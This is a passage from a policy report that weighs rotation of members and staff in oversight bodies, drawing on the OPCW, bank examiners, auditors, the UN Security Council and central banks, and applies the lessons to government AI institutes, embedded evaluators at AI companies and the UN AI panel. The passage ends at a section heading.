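The standstill has left practical questions about vaccines unanswered. The Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the CDC's recommendations had stopped, according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026). At a conference in October, former CDC director Rochelle Walensky listed other unanswered questions, including whether to offer babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reports her remarks. IDSA Reporter is published by one of the medical groups that sued.

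Kennedy's original decision to replace the members was only one of several causes of this damage. Murphy's order stopped the meetings, although it did so because of how Kennedy had chosen the replacements. The CDC has also lost senior staff. Demetre Daskalakis ran its immunisation centre until he resigned in August 2025, and now advises doctors to check the agency's publications against other sources.

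The committee's standing may not recover fully even if it can meet again. In June 2026 the department gave it a new charter that, according to Walensky, narrowed its role in recommending vaccines. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported that President Trump has also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. If choosing them took two years again, a fully vetted committee would not be in place until around the end of 2028.

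Meanwhile, professional societies have published their own vaccine recommendations, and an independent group, the Vaccine Integrity Project, publishes its evidence reviews along with its methods for finding studies. The expertise still exists, but it has moved outside the government. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work "a Band-Aid" and said they lacked the resources to replace the committee. The societies also can't decide what the federal vaccine programme for children will pay for.

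The vaccine specialists and the EPA's particle panel could continue their work after being dismissed because most of the studies they needed were public. Dismissed AI advisers would find it much harder to set up a substitute panel, because much of an AI panel's evidence is confidential.

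## Should inspectors and technical staff rotate as well?

When the members of an AI panel leave, the staff who prepared their work usually stay. If the EU's AI Office lost its staff when the scientific panel lost its members, the newcomers would have nobody to ask.

Technical staff also do the oversight work that depends most on skill and memory, because they run the tests and know what a company told them last time. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on some confidential information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. New evaluators would first have had to learn that this information existed.

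But these staff spend far more time with AI companies than any panel member does, so a company has more chances to win them over. Chemical weapons inspectors, bank examiners and auditors all work under rules that limit how long they can stay, and some of these rules lead to a greater loss of knowledge than others.

### Seven years at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. Since 1999 its rules have limited most professional staff to seven years of total service.

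The official reason for the limit is that the OPCW is a "non-career organisation". The decision in OPCW (2003) repeats that principle without arguing for it, and sets turnover at an average of one-seventh of the affected staff a year. Later debates show that governments like the limit partly because each departure opens a post for someone from another country. The treaty that created the OPCW calls for recruiting as widely as possible.

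The OPCW's tenure limit exempts support staff and language staff, according to Gordon and Ward Neiman's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). A translator, unlike a chemical weapons inspector, can therefore spend a whole career there.

If inspectors joined at an even pace and all stayed for seven years, one in seven would leave each year and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. In practice, they leave in waves. According to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the seven-year limit in 2023. At an even pace, that many would leave each year only if the inspectorate had 245 people, far more than the OPCW has.

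An earlier exception may have helped cause this wave. The OPCW had allowed some staff to stay past seven years, as a "one-time measure" that expired in April 2016. Anyone hired to replace them that year reached the seven-year limit in 2023.

The pandemic gave junior inspectors fewer chances to gain field experience, so fewer were ready to lead a team when the veterans left. An inspector hired at the start of 2019 spent two of their seven years in 2020 and 2021, when there was much less to inspect. AI evaluators could lose time in the same way if a company took months to give them access to a model.

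Some of the expertise that left in 2023 had probably become less useful. The last declared chemical weapons stockpiles were destroyed that July, so the OPCW needed fewer people to monitor destruction and more who could inspect industry or investigate attacks. A seven-year limit makes this shift easier because managers can refill posts with different specialists without dismissing anyone.

The OPCW's internal auditors examined how it recruited and promoted inspectors between January 2019 and November 2022. They found a well-structured process that needed some improvement, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023). Their seven recommendations covered areas such as recruitment plans, the mix of specialisms, training inspectors in more than one field and rehiring decisions. The audit summary does not estimate how much knowledge the OPCW loses when inspectors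 leave.

### Exceptions to the limit

Governments have loosened the seven-year rule repeatedly.

| Decision | Who can serve longer | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Staff with exceptional contract extensions | Due to end in 2009; later extended to April 2016 for some work |
| 2014, renewed in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024 | Former inspectors, rehired for up to three years | At most 20% of inspectors under the 2017 and 2024 terms |
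| 2023 | Staff given one-year extensions, up to three times | At most 10 posts at a time |
| 2025 | Former staff, rehired for another seven years | At most 20 posts at a time, and once per person |

The rehiring of inspectors is the most revealing exception, because every rehired inspector is someone the OPCW had to let go and then could not replace. The OPCW may rehire inspectors only when no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available. Governments still call the scheme "exceptional and interim" after four renewals, but in OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017) they also called it a "critical requirement" for continuity in the inspectorate.

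The later exceptions go beyond inspectors. In OPCW (2023), governments accepted that problems with the tenure policy might limit the organisation's ability to do its job. Most delegations in that year's talks supported modest changes, but some opposed a general right to rehire former staff. Gordon and Ward Neiman report that these opponents feared it would further disadvantage regions that already had too few people at the OPCW. Rehiring a former expert leaves one fewer post for a newcomer from an under-represented country.

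Sixteen months later, governments accepted general rehiring (OPCW, 2025). Returning staff should normally have been away for at least three years, although the director-general can waive this requirement. A person could now serve two seven-year periods. Governments will review the general rehiring policy in 2027. They were due to review the older scheme for inspectors at their 2026 conference, which met from 23 to 27 November (allAfrica, *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2026).

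None of this measures whether inspections got worse. Managers generally like more freedom over whom they keep, so their support for exceptions is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence is that the governments that chose the limit have repeatedly agreed to relax it, even though many of them want their own nationals in those posts.

### What the Syria team knew

The OPCW began its hardest job so far in October 2013, when it entered Syria during the civil war to oversee the removal and destruction of the government's declared chemical weapons. Its inspectors had never worked in a war zone for the organisation. They learned security procedures, negotiated with Syrian officials and the UN, and wrote reports for diplomats, often with no precedent. The director-general ran the operation through a small group outside the normal hierarchy.

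For *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), the OPCW sent a questionnaire to 104 current and former staff, and Trapp, an outside consultant, interviewed 33. He judged the mission a success but found that it had relied heavily on individuals, which left the organisation vulnerable. By December 2015, less than fifteen months after the joint mission with the UN closed, many of the people with key roles had left.

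The seven-year limit may not explain every departure, but more staff were about to leave, and the old exception was due to expire four months later. Rehiring was not always easy, because few outsiders had the right background. Trapp thought written records could preserve some of the experience, but he argued that the OPCW needed permanent staff in the most important areas and a way to expand quickly in an emergency if it was to stay competent. Almost ten years later, OPCW (2025) described a new Office of Special Missions with a core staff for such operations.

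The review also casts doubt on whether rotation keeps an institution adaptable. Trapp wrote that sixteen years of routine inspections had created an institutional culture unsuited to anything else. The seven-year limit had not prevented that, although exceptions had kept some veterans in place. New inspectors presumably learned the routine from existing staff and manuals, much as members of March's simulated organisation adopt its code. An AI office that replaces its evaluators every few years could likewise keep running outdated tests.

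### Nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also normally limits professional staff to seven years. It has more freedom than the OPCW to keep some of them longer. OPCW governments have noted several times that comparable organisations apply their limits more flexibly, and delegations cited the IAEA as an example in the 2023 talks.

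Flexibility did not solve the IAEA's staffing problems. In 2005, GAO, the US audit office, warned that the agency faced a staffing crisis because many inspectors and managers were due to retire within five years (*IAEA Has Strengthened Its Safeguards and Nuclear Security Programs, but Weaknesses Need to Be Addressed*). It urged the US government to press for reform of the personnel practices that made it harder to recruit and keep critical staff.

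Retirement can have the same effect as rotation on a body that hires many people at once. Letting inspectors stay for a whole career delays the wave of departures, but more experience is lost when they leave. Spreading recruitment over several years helps with or without a tenure limit.

### Bank examiners

American bank supervisors lose less knowledge when they rotate staff to limit familiarity. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. It normally moves the examiner in charge to another assignment after five years, but the old examiner still works for the agency and can answer the new one's questions. An OPCW inspector who reaches seven years, by contrast, leaves the organisation.

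The case of Riggs Bank in Washington shows why supervisors worry. The bank hid accounts belonging to the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2004 that the examiner in charge had acted more like an advocate for the bank than an independent regulator. He had advised against formal action in 2001 and had kept material about the Pinochet accounts out of his agency's electronic records. He then retired and took a job at Riggs.

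The examiner had been in charge for about four years, so a five-year limit would not have removed him in time. Congress instead passed a law in 2004 that bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they supervised. The case also shows that a captured official can damage institutional memory while still in the job, since a successor who relied on the electronic records would have missed the accounts.

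The best statistical evidence comes from state-chartered banks in the US, which federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Because the schedule is set in advance, this is not simply a result of the tougher supervisor getting the worse banks.

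That supports giving a second team a regular turn, since each supervisor noticed or acted on things that the other let pass. It is much weaker evidence of capture, because the study found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs in banking. It attributed the gap mainly to the weight each supervisor gave the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. The study also compares agencies, so it does not show what happens when one agency changes its lead examiner.

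Familiarity may set in too quickly for any normal rotation to prevent it. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its bank supervision. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." That is one person's impression, but if it is even roughly right, replacing examiners every five years cannot be the main protection against it.

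### Company auditors

Auditors provide better evidence on rotation because many companies have them and their work leaves records such as fees, hours and accounts. They also have a stronger reason than bank examiners to please the company they examine, because it pays them.

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, for most of that time at least every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) uses data on hours and fees that companies do not usually publish. In the first year after a forced change, the new firm worked about 17% more hours but charged about 16% less. In later years it charged more than usual, which outweighed the discount.

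Audit quality also suffered. Companies' reported earnings were less reliable in a new auditor's first three years, which are a third of a full term under a nine-year limit, than later in the term.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), a second Italian study, reached a compatible result. Under the nine-year system, firms served up to three terms of three years each. The study found that auditors became more conservative in the last term, when they could no longer be reappointed. Term-limited American legislators worked a little less in their final term, but Italian auditors seem to have become stricter. One likely reason is that another firm would soon go through the same accounts.

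Replacing only the person in charge looks more promising. In the US, the partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. China has a similar rule, which Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* They found that auditors required more corrections to companies' draft accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year than at other times.

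This suggests that departing partners tidy up their work before a colleague sees it, and that new partners notice things their predecessors had accepted. The firm keeps its files and the rest of its team, which may be why the first year looks much better than when a whole firm is replaced. But the two countries' results are based on different measures, so they do not prove that changing partners is better than changing firms.

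### AI institutes have turnover without rotation

Government AI institutes have had trouble keeping people even though no rule makes them leave. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a year into the job and shortly after the presidency changed hands. That June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission, so her successors had to learn the job while its purpose was changing.

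Britain's AI Security Institute has changed leaders too. Oliver Ilott ran it in its early years, and by late 2025 Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director. Its technical leaders have included Geoffrey Irving, previously at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, previously at OpenAI. Such hires bring knowledge of the companies that the government would struggle to get otherwise. They may also bring old friendships and assumptions, so a newcomer is not necessarily less familiar with a company than the person they replace.

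Pay makes it harder for governments to keep such people. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, a very high salary for the civil service. Anthropic was advertising research posts with base salaries above $300,000, before any shares. People who stay in government give up a lot of money, especially the strongest evaluators.

The EU's AI Office has a tenure limit as well as a pay gap. It has hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, and the Commission can normally keep staff on this kind of contract for no more than six years. The office was set up in 2024 and has recruited most of its evaluators since, so those who stay will reach the limit between about 2030 and 2032. The OPCW's experience in 2023 shows the risk of many experienced people reaching a tenure limit together. With a unit of only 36 people, the AI Office could lose most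 of its memory of the first enforcement cases within two years.

The International Renewable Energy Agency had a similar debate about limiting how long its staff could stay. In its *Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy*, the agency argued that turnover was especially harmful at its stage of development. It also pointed out that many of its staff depended on unpredictable project funding, which already brought in new people regularly. Both arguments apply to AI institutes, which are young and already gain fresh knowledge and lose experienced people through the job market.

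A rule forcing evaluators to leave after a few years would add to the loss of staff that governments are already struggling to control. It would also remove the people who had turned down better-paid work to stay. Moving evaluators from one company's models to another's, as bank supervisors move between banks, makes much more sense. The evaluators lose touch with the first company's staff, and the institute keeps their skills and their memory of the case.

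Reassigning staff is harder for a small team. If only two people understand how a company tests for biological risks, moving one of them temporarily removes half of that knowledge from the case. The OPCW's auditors recommended giving attention to cross-training for inspectors. Reassignment would disrupt an AI institute less if it trained each evaluator to cover at least two companies.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

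Some evaluators now work much more closely with AI companies than government staff usually do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

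These terms protect what evaluators can see and say, but leave open how long one person should stay. A bank supervisor decides which examiner to send to a bank and when to move them, and the bank has to accept it. The AI companies, by contrast, let evaluators in voluntarily, so a company unhappy with a particular evaluator could make it difficult for that person to continue. A fixed posting of several years would offer some protection, because an early departure would be easy to notice and would need an explanation.

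Long access also makes these evaluators useful. Someone who sees a company's internal discussions for a year can learn which results its researchers trust and notice when a published report leaves out a concern that staff took seriously. Confidentiality would prevent the evaluator from sharing much of this knowledge with a successor.

The Italian results suggest that replacing all the evaluators could lower quality for some time, but probably for less than three years. A financial auditor usually completes one full audit a year, but METR published three reviews of Anthropic in 2026, so its staff can learn from more rounds of work in the same time.

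With six people at Anthropic, METR could replace two a year. Each would stay for three years, and newcomers would always join four experienced colleagues. METR could change the team leader at a different time. Because METR also works with OpenAI, evaluators could move between the two companies without leaving METR, though they would have to keep each company's secrets from the other. The companies might object to these moves, but a gap between postings would make them easier to accept.

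Rotating staff doesn't stop them from later taking jobs at companies they inspected, and the embedded evaluators spend every day with potential employers. Congress was able to impose a one-year waiting period on bank examiners because they worked for the government. METR and the other assessors would have to write a waiting period into their own contracts, and some good candidates would turn down the job because of it.

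## Does rotation make an oversight body more legitimate?

Rotation may be worth some loss of knowledge if it makes an oversight body more legitimate. Otherwise, fresh knowledge and protection against capture must be enough to justify rotation.

Three groups matter for a body that oversees frontier AI. Governments create it and can refuse to cooperate with it. The public can support it when a company or a minister wants it abolished. The companies hold the information it needs. The evidence about governments and the public is decent, but almost all of it is about the UN rather than AI.

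### The argument for taking turns

In theory, governments accept each other's turns on a rotating body because they will get their own. Reformers of the UN Security Council extend this argument to membership in general. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's *UN Security Council Reform* (2023) predicted that without structural change the Council's performance and legitimacy would "inevitably suffer".

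The political scientist Ian Hurd objected in *Myths of Membership* (2008) that people assume this link between membership and legitimacy but seldom test it. The link depends on the doubtful assumptions that a government without a seat will think better of the Council because another country has one, and that it will still do so when the Council decides against it.

Expecting a turn is also a weak reason to accept the Council's decisions. Five elected seats open each year for 188 states, so with equal turns each state would be elected about every 38 years. In practice the turns are very unequal. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) lists Japan and Brazil as serving 16 years each between 1946 and 2001, while Laos never served. Money may also affect who gets a turn. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports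 that states that give more aid are more likely to win a seat, though generous donors also tend to be rich and well connected.

The EU Council presidency fits the theory much better because every country gets its turn in a fixed order. The AI Board, however, is moving from a rotating chair to an elected one.

### What governments complain about

Every year the UN General Assembly debates the Security Council's annual report. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, analysed every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all. They recorded each statement that praised or criticised the Council's procedures, its results or its respect for its legal mandate. They counted a complaint only once if a speaker repeated it within a speech.

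Of the 1,531 statements governments made about the Council, 73% were negative. The Council had ten rotating seats throughout, so rotation is not enough to satisfy governments. Rotation may still help, since nobody knows what governments would have said about a Council with only permanent members.

Procedure attracted 65% of governments' criticism of the Council, results 24% and the legal mandate 11%. The gap between procedure and results is much smaller when individual complaints are compared. Limits on who takes part in decisions and failure to do the Council's job each accounted for 19% of the criticism. Lack of transparency accounted for another 20%, but a body can become more transparent without replacing any members.

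Diplomats have their own motives for what they say. Non-democracies objected to the Council's procedures even more than democracies did, and Binder and Heupel attribute this to a wish for more influence rather than a commitment to democracy.

States on the Council criticised it less, and Binder and Heupel suggest that even two years as a member creates some loyalty. In *The Politics of Legitimation in International Organizations*, Binder and Heupel (2021) returned to the same debates, statistically modelled how many supportive and critical statements each state made, and again found that elected members were more likely to speak in the Council's favour.

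This is the best evidence that serving on a body makes a government view it more favorably. But members who praise the Council are also defending their own work, and at any time 178 countries have no seat. Both analyses group former members with all other non-members, so they do not show whether the goodwill lasts after a state's term ends.

Binder and Heupel also found that governments whose foreign policy differed more from that of the US were more likely to challenge the Council's legitimacy. An AI body that seemed to be controlled by one powerful country would probably face similar challenges, even if its other seats rotated often.

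### What the public responds to

In late 2016, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg ran an online survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the US, published as *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019). Most participants first read a short favourable description of an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Because participants were assigned at random, the difference between the groups' ratings measures the effect of the description.

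Respondents did this for the UN's work on military conflict (mainly the Security Council's job), the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table combines all three.

| What people read about | Type | Gain in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
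| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, but none was much larger than half a point. Descriptions of results added 0.43 points on average and descriptions of procedure added 0.38, so neither clearly matters more.

An equal say is the quality closest to rotation, and it had the smallest effect. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed the three organisations separately, with fewer answers for each, an equal say had no significant effect for any of them. For the UN's work on conflict, only transparency and benefits to democracy had a significant effect.

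The experiment's participants did not read about rotation. Rotating seats might impress people even less than giving every country an equal say, because a country that gets a seat once in a generation has no vote in between. But Dellmuth and colleagues think their figures understate the real effects, because respondents read only one description and people react more strongly to bad news than to good.

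These results suggest that public confidence could fall overall if rotation made a body look fairer but work less efficiently. That is partly a guess, because the experiment tested each quality separately. But Dellmuth and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that democratic procedure might stop winning confidence when a body fails to solve problems. If an AI overseer missed a dangerous model because its new members misread a safety report, few people would be reassured by the fairness of rotation.

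An advisory panel may lose less this way than a regulator would. Five of the six qualities raised confidence in the IMF, two raised it in the UN's work on conflict, and none raised it in the UN's work on climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest as one explanation that people hold organisations with more authority to higher standards. If so, people would expect more of the EU's AI Office, which has enforcement powers, than of the UN's AI panel.

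### Do rotating seats protect the permanent ones?

Some critics think rotation gives legitimacy to the wrong countries, the ones with permanent seats. Abhinandan Kumar, a doctoral researcher at Jadavpur University in India, calls the Security Council's elected seats a "safety valve" because countries compete for two-year terms when they might otherwise challenge the Council's structure, and the five permanent members keep their vetoes. In 1963, the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the Council but left the veto unchanged.

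The mathematics of voting supports him. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by Barry O'Neill that uses the Shapley-Shubik index. In this index, the fifteen members join a coalition one at a time, and a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which its vote turns defeat into victory. An elected member's vote does this only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members. Each permanent member therefore has 19.6% of the power, while the ten elected members together have about 2%, or less than 0.2% each.

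However, the index covers only votes and is calculated as if every order were equally likely. Elected members have also changed the Council's decisions through drafting and persuasion, as they did on aid deliveries to Syria. Kumar's own examples are partly evidence against the safety valve, because India, Japan, Brazil and Germany use their elected terms to argue that they deserve permanent seats. An occasional turn can therefore strengthen a challenge to the permanent members as well as defuse one.

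Another group of countries, including Italy, Pakistan and South Korea, opposes new permanent seats. It wants a Council of up to 27 members, with all the additional seats elected, some for longer, renewable terms. These governments evidently think more rotation would make the Council fairer, but it would also give them more chances to serve.

Giving a few states permanent seats may hurt a body's reputation more than rotating the other seats helps it. Research by Tana Johnson, cited by Dellmuth and colleagues, found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the US and Russia a special say. An AI body with permanent seats for the US and China and short terms for everyone else would invite the same complaint.

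### Do short terms keep members independent?

A member whose power ends on a known date should be a poor investment for anyone trying to buy influence. Kuziemko and Werker tested this by comparing the US aid that developing countries received while on the Security Council with what the same countries received in other years. Their data cover economic and military aid from 1946 to 2001. The basic model amounts to

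ln(aid) = β·(on the Council) + the country's usual level + the average for the year + regional trend + remainder.

The estimate of β is 0.466, which means aid was about 59% higher while a country was on the Council (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59). That widely quoted figure is correct but imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to about 155%.

The variation in extra aid between years is more convincing than the average. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the UN and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the years with the least coverage and almost 170% more in the years with the most. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis.

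The timing also suggests that the seat caused the increase.

| Year | Change in US aid | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | No |
| Year of election | +52% | At the 10% level |
| First year on the Council | +55% | No |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | At the 1% level |
| First year after leaving | +22% | No |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | No |

If these countries had simply been growing more prominent, their aid would probably have started rising earlier. If serving had drawn attention to their needs, the aid should have stayed high for longer.

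The size of the increase depends heavily on how the model treats years without aid. Kuziemko and Werker counted each such year as $1 of aid, so a country that went from nothing to a few million dollars shows an enormous percentage increase. When they left those years out, members' aid rose by about 40% in the busiest years and was lower than usual in the quietest.

They estimated that a typical developing country on the Council in a busy year could expect an extra $45 million from the US and $8 million from the UN. The UN increase came mainly from UNICEF, its children's agency, which had always had an American director. The US evidently valued these countries' votes more highly than an index of 0.2% suggests.

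Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the money changed any votes. Nobody knows how a member would have voted without it, and resolutions that would fail seldom reach a vote. Governments can also use threats. Yemen lost US aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

Later research has strengthened the finding that temporary members get more money. Axel Dreher, James Vreeland and their colleagues found a similar pattern in financing from the World Bank and the IMF. Binder and Heupel note recent work suggesting that elected members use the Council to advance their material interests.

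Rotation limited how long any one country received the extra aid, but it did not protect the seat from influence, because the US could give extra aid to the next member too. Aid was already rising in the year of the election. An AI company could similarly offer research funding or future jobs to a panel's current members. Fixed terms would end too late to prevent this influence if members yield to it as quickly as some bank examiners reportedly do.

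### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

When governments negotiated the UN's scientific panel on AI in 2025, a central dispute was whether they should have any influence over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

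Oweke warns that government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, but that complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to policy. In the UN's climate panel, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. That gives them a stake in the result, but reports take years to finish, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel has little time for such a process because it reports every year.

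While the talks were under way, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report. A council of 40 states could then add dissenting footnotes, change the wording by a two-thirds majority and approve the final text. States could take turns on such a council without removing the people who understand the models. But two thirds of the states could delete a finding they disliked, and scientists might then stop trusting the report.

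The General Assembly did not create such a council. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure.

The panel excluded governments, but the United States still opposed it. Many developing countries voted for the panel's first members even though they had not secured the link they wanted.

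The two sides did agree that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but four of its forty members work mainly for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Their successors could come from the same companies, because so much of the expertise is there.

### What the companies accept

Nobody seems to have measured what makes AI companies accept an overseer, but their behaviour offers some clues. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have given close access to METR and other outside evaluators, whose main qualification is technical skill. Neither case suggests that companies care whether an overseer's members rotate.

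A company's approval is a poor test of whether rotation is working. Companies have good reasons to dislike rotation, since each new member is another person who may learn their secrets and needs the same system explained again. But they may also like it because it weakens scrutiny, as newcomers are less likely to notice when an answer contradicts one from two years ago.

A regulator with legal powers can partly do without that approval. But a company that expects the regulator's staff to misread its information has one more reason to fight a demand for it in court.

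## Which designs keep expertise and memory while members rotate?

A body with more members than votes can rotate the right to vote while every member keeps a seat. Two of the world's largest central banks do this.

### Rotating the vote

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. Twelve people vote: the seven governors, the president of the New York bank and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, according to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*. The presidents of the Chicago and Cleveland banks vote every second year, and the other nine vote every third. This rotation has not changed since 1943. When every post is filled, nineteen people take part in each discussion, including the seven presidents who have no vote that year.

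The vote belongs to the bank, regardless of who is president. Atlanta, for example, had an interim president in 2026 and is due to vote in 2027. Rotating votes therefore does nothing to keep a particular expert, and a president who retires still takes their memory with them, but the rotation itself doesn't cause anyone to leave.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a similar system since January 2015, when Lithuania became the nineteenth country to adopt the euro. EU law requires rotation once the ECB's Governing Council has more than 18 national governors, so that it can still make decisions as it grows. According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014), which the bank updated in January 2026, the six members of its executive board always vote. The governors of the five largest economies share four votes, and the other 16 governors share eleven. The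 votes rotate monthly, so a governor from a large country votes 80% of the time and one from a smaller country about 69%. In any month, six of the 21 governors have no vote.

Baez Seara and Deyanova explain in *A new member at the table* (2026) that governors without a vote still receive every document and may speak. The council usually decides by consensus, so a good argument may matter as much as a vote.

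Members might stop preparing when they have no vote. Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022), in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions*, tested this on the FOMC, where votes rotate on a fixed schedule regardless of the state of the economy. They analysed transcripts of 160 meetings from 1994 to 2013 and regional presidents' speeches between meetings. A president without a vote might argue harder to compensate, or argue less because the effort is less likely to affect the decision.

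To find out which, they looked at how presidents reacted when unemployment in their own district differed from the national rate, which gives a president more reason to argue. Their model for speeches amounts to

probability of a speech = Φ(a + b·gap + c·vote + g·gap·vote).

The term *a* accounts for each president's usual habits and for conditions in that period, and the gap is the difference in unemployment. *Vote* is 1 in a voting year and 0 otherwise, and Φ turns the total into a probability. If presidents compensate for losing the vote, *g* should be negative, but the estimate was clearly positive, at 0.337. Each extra percentage point of gap raised the chance of a speech by 8.6% in voting years. In other years the figure was 6.5%, which could be due to chance. Voting presidents also matched the tone of their speeches, and of their first remarks in each meeting, more closely to unemployment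 at home. The results for speaking time in meetings were inconclusive.

A vote therefore seems to motivate members, but they still give speeches without one. Presidents gave no speech in about 66% of the periods between meetings, whether or not they had a vote. Ehrmann and colleagues measured efforts to persuade, which are only a rough sign of whether someone is keeping up with the subject. Nobody has tested whether presidents are as well informed when they regain the vote as when they lost it.

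The extra effort also had a regional slant. Bond markets reacted less to speeches by presidents who had a vote, probably because those speeches reflected local conditions more. In an earlier study they cite, Tillmann found that non-voting presidents who wanted higher interest rates predicted too much inflation, while those who wanted lower rates predicted too little. A non-voting member of an AI panel might similarly exaggerate a risk to be heard.

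Rotating votes would suit an international AI body that had to make binding decisions with dozens of member states. They would be much harder to use for confidential cases, because every non-voter in the room would also learn a company's secrets. The EU's scientific panel takes the opposite approach, restricting company data to three members per task.

### A permanent core for the AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects government bodies that test advanced AI. Shortly before the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a small secretariat with two permanent members, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating members. Countries with less developed work on AI safety could join working groups but would have no vote.

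Britain and the United States had the most developed institutes and were already organising the network's work informally. Making their role permanent would have kept the knowledge gained from that work in the same institutes. Adan and colleagues wanted a modest secretariat that would not become an "independent power center", and expected more rotation as other institutes matured. They also mentioned three options for later: a secretariat inside one institute, one inside an organisation such as the OECD, and full rotation like the G7's.

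The number of rotating places affects whether the two permanent members hold a majority and how often each other country serves. The permanent members would outnumber a single rotating member, but with three rotating places they would be a minority of five. The network has ten members, so eight would share the rotating places. If each turn lasted a year, a country would serve once every eight years with one place, and once every two years and eight months on average with three. The proposal does not set the length of a turn.

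Members with a permanent place can also lose interest. Seven months after the San Francisco meeting, the US government renamed its institute and changed its mission. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still has the same ten members and has published a best-practice document, UK AISI (2026) reports.

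In practice, Britain's institute probably holds much of the network's memory. That is efficient, but the institute has itself changed its name and leadership. It has described coordination as its role "in 2026", so another member may take over. If that happens, the network will lose procedural knowledge unless some of the British staff who organised it stay involved.

### A lasting team for the summits

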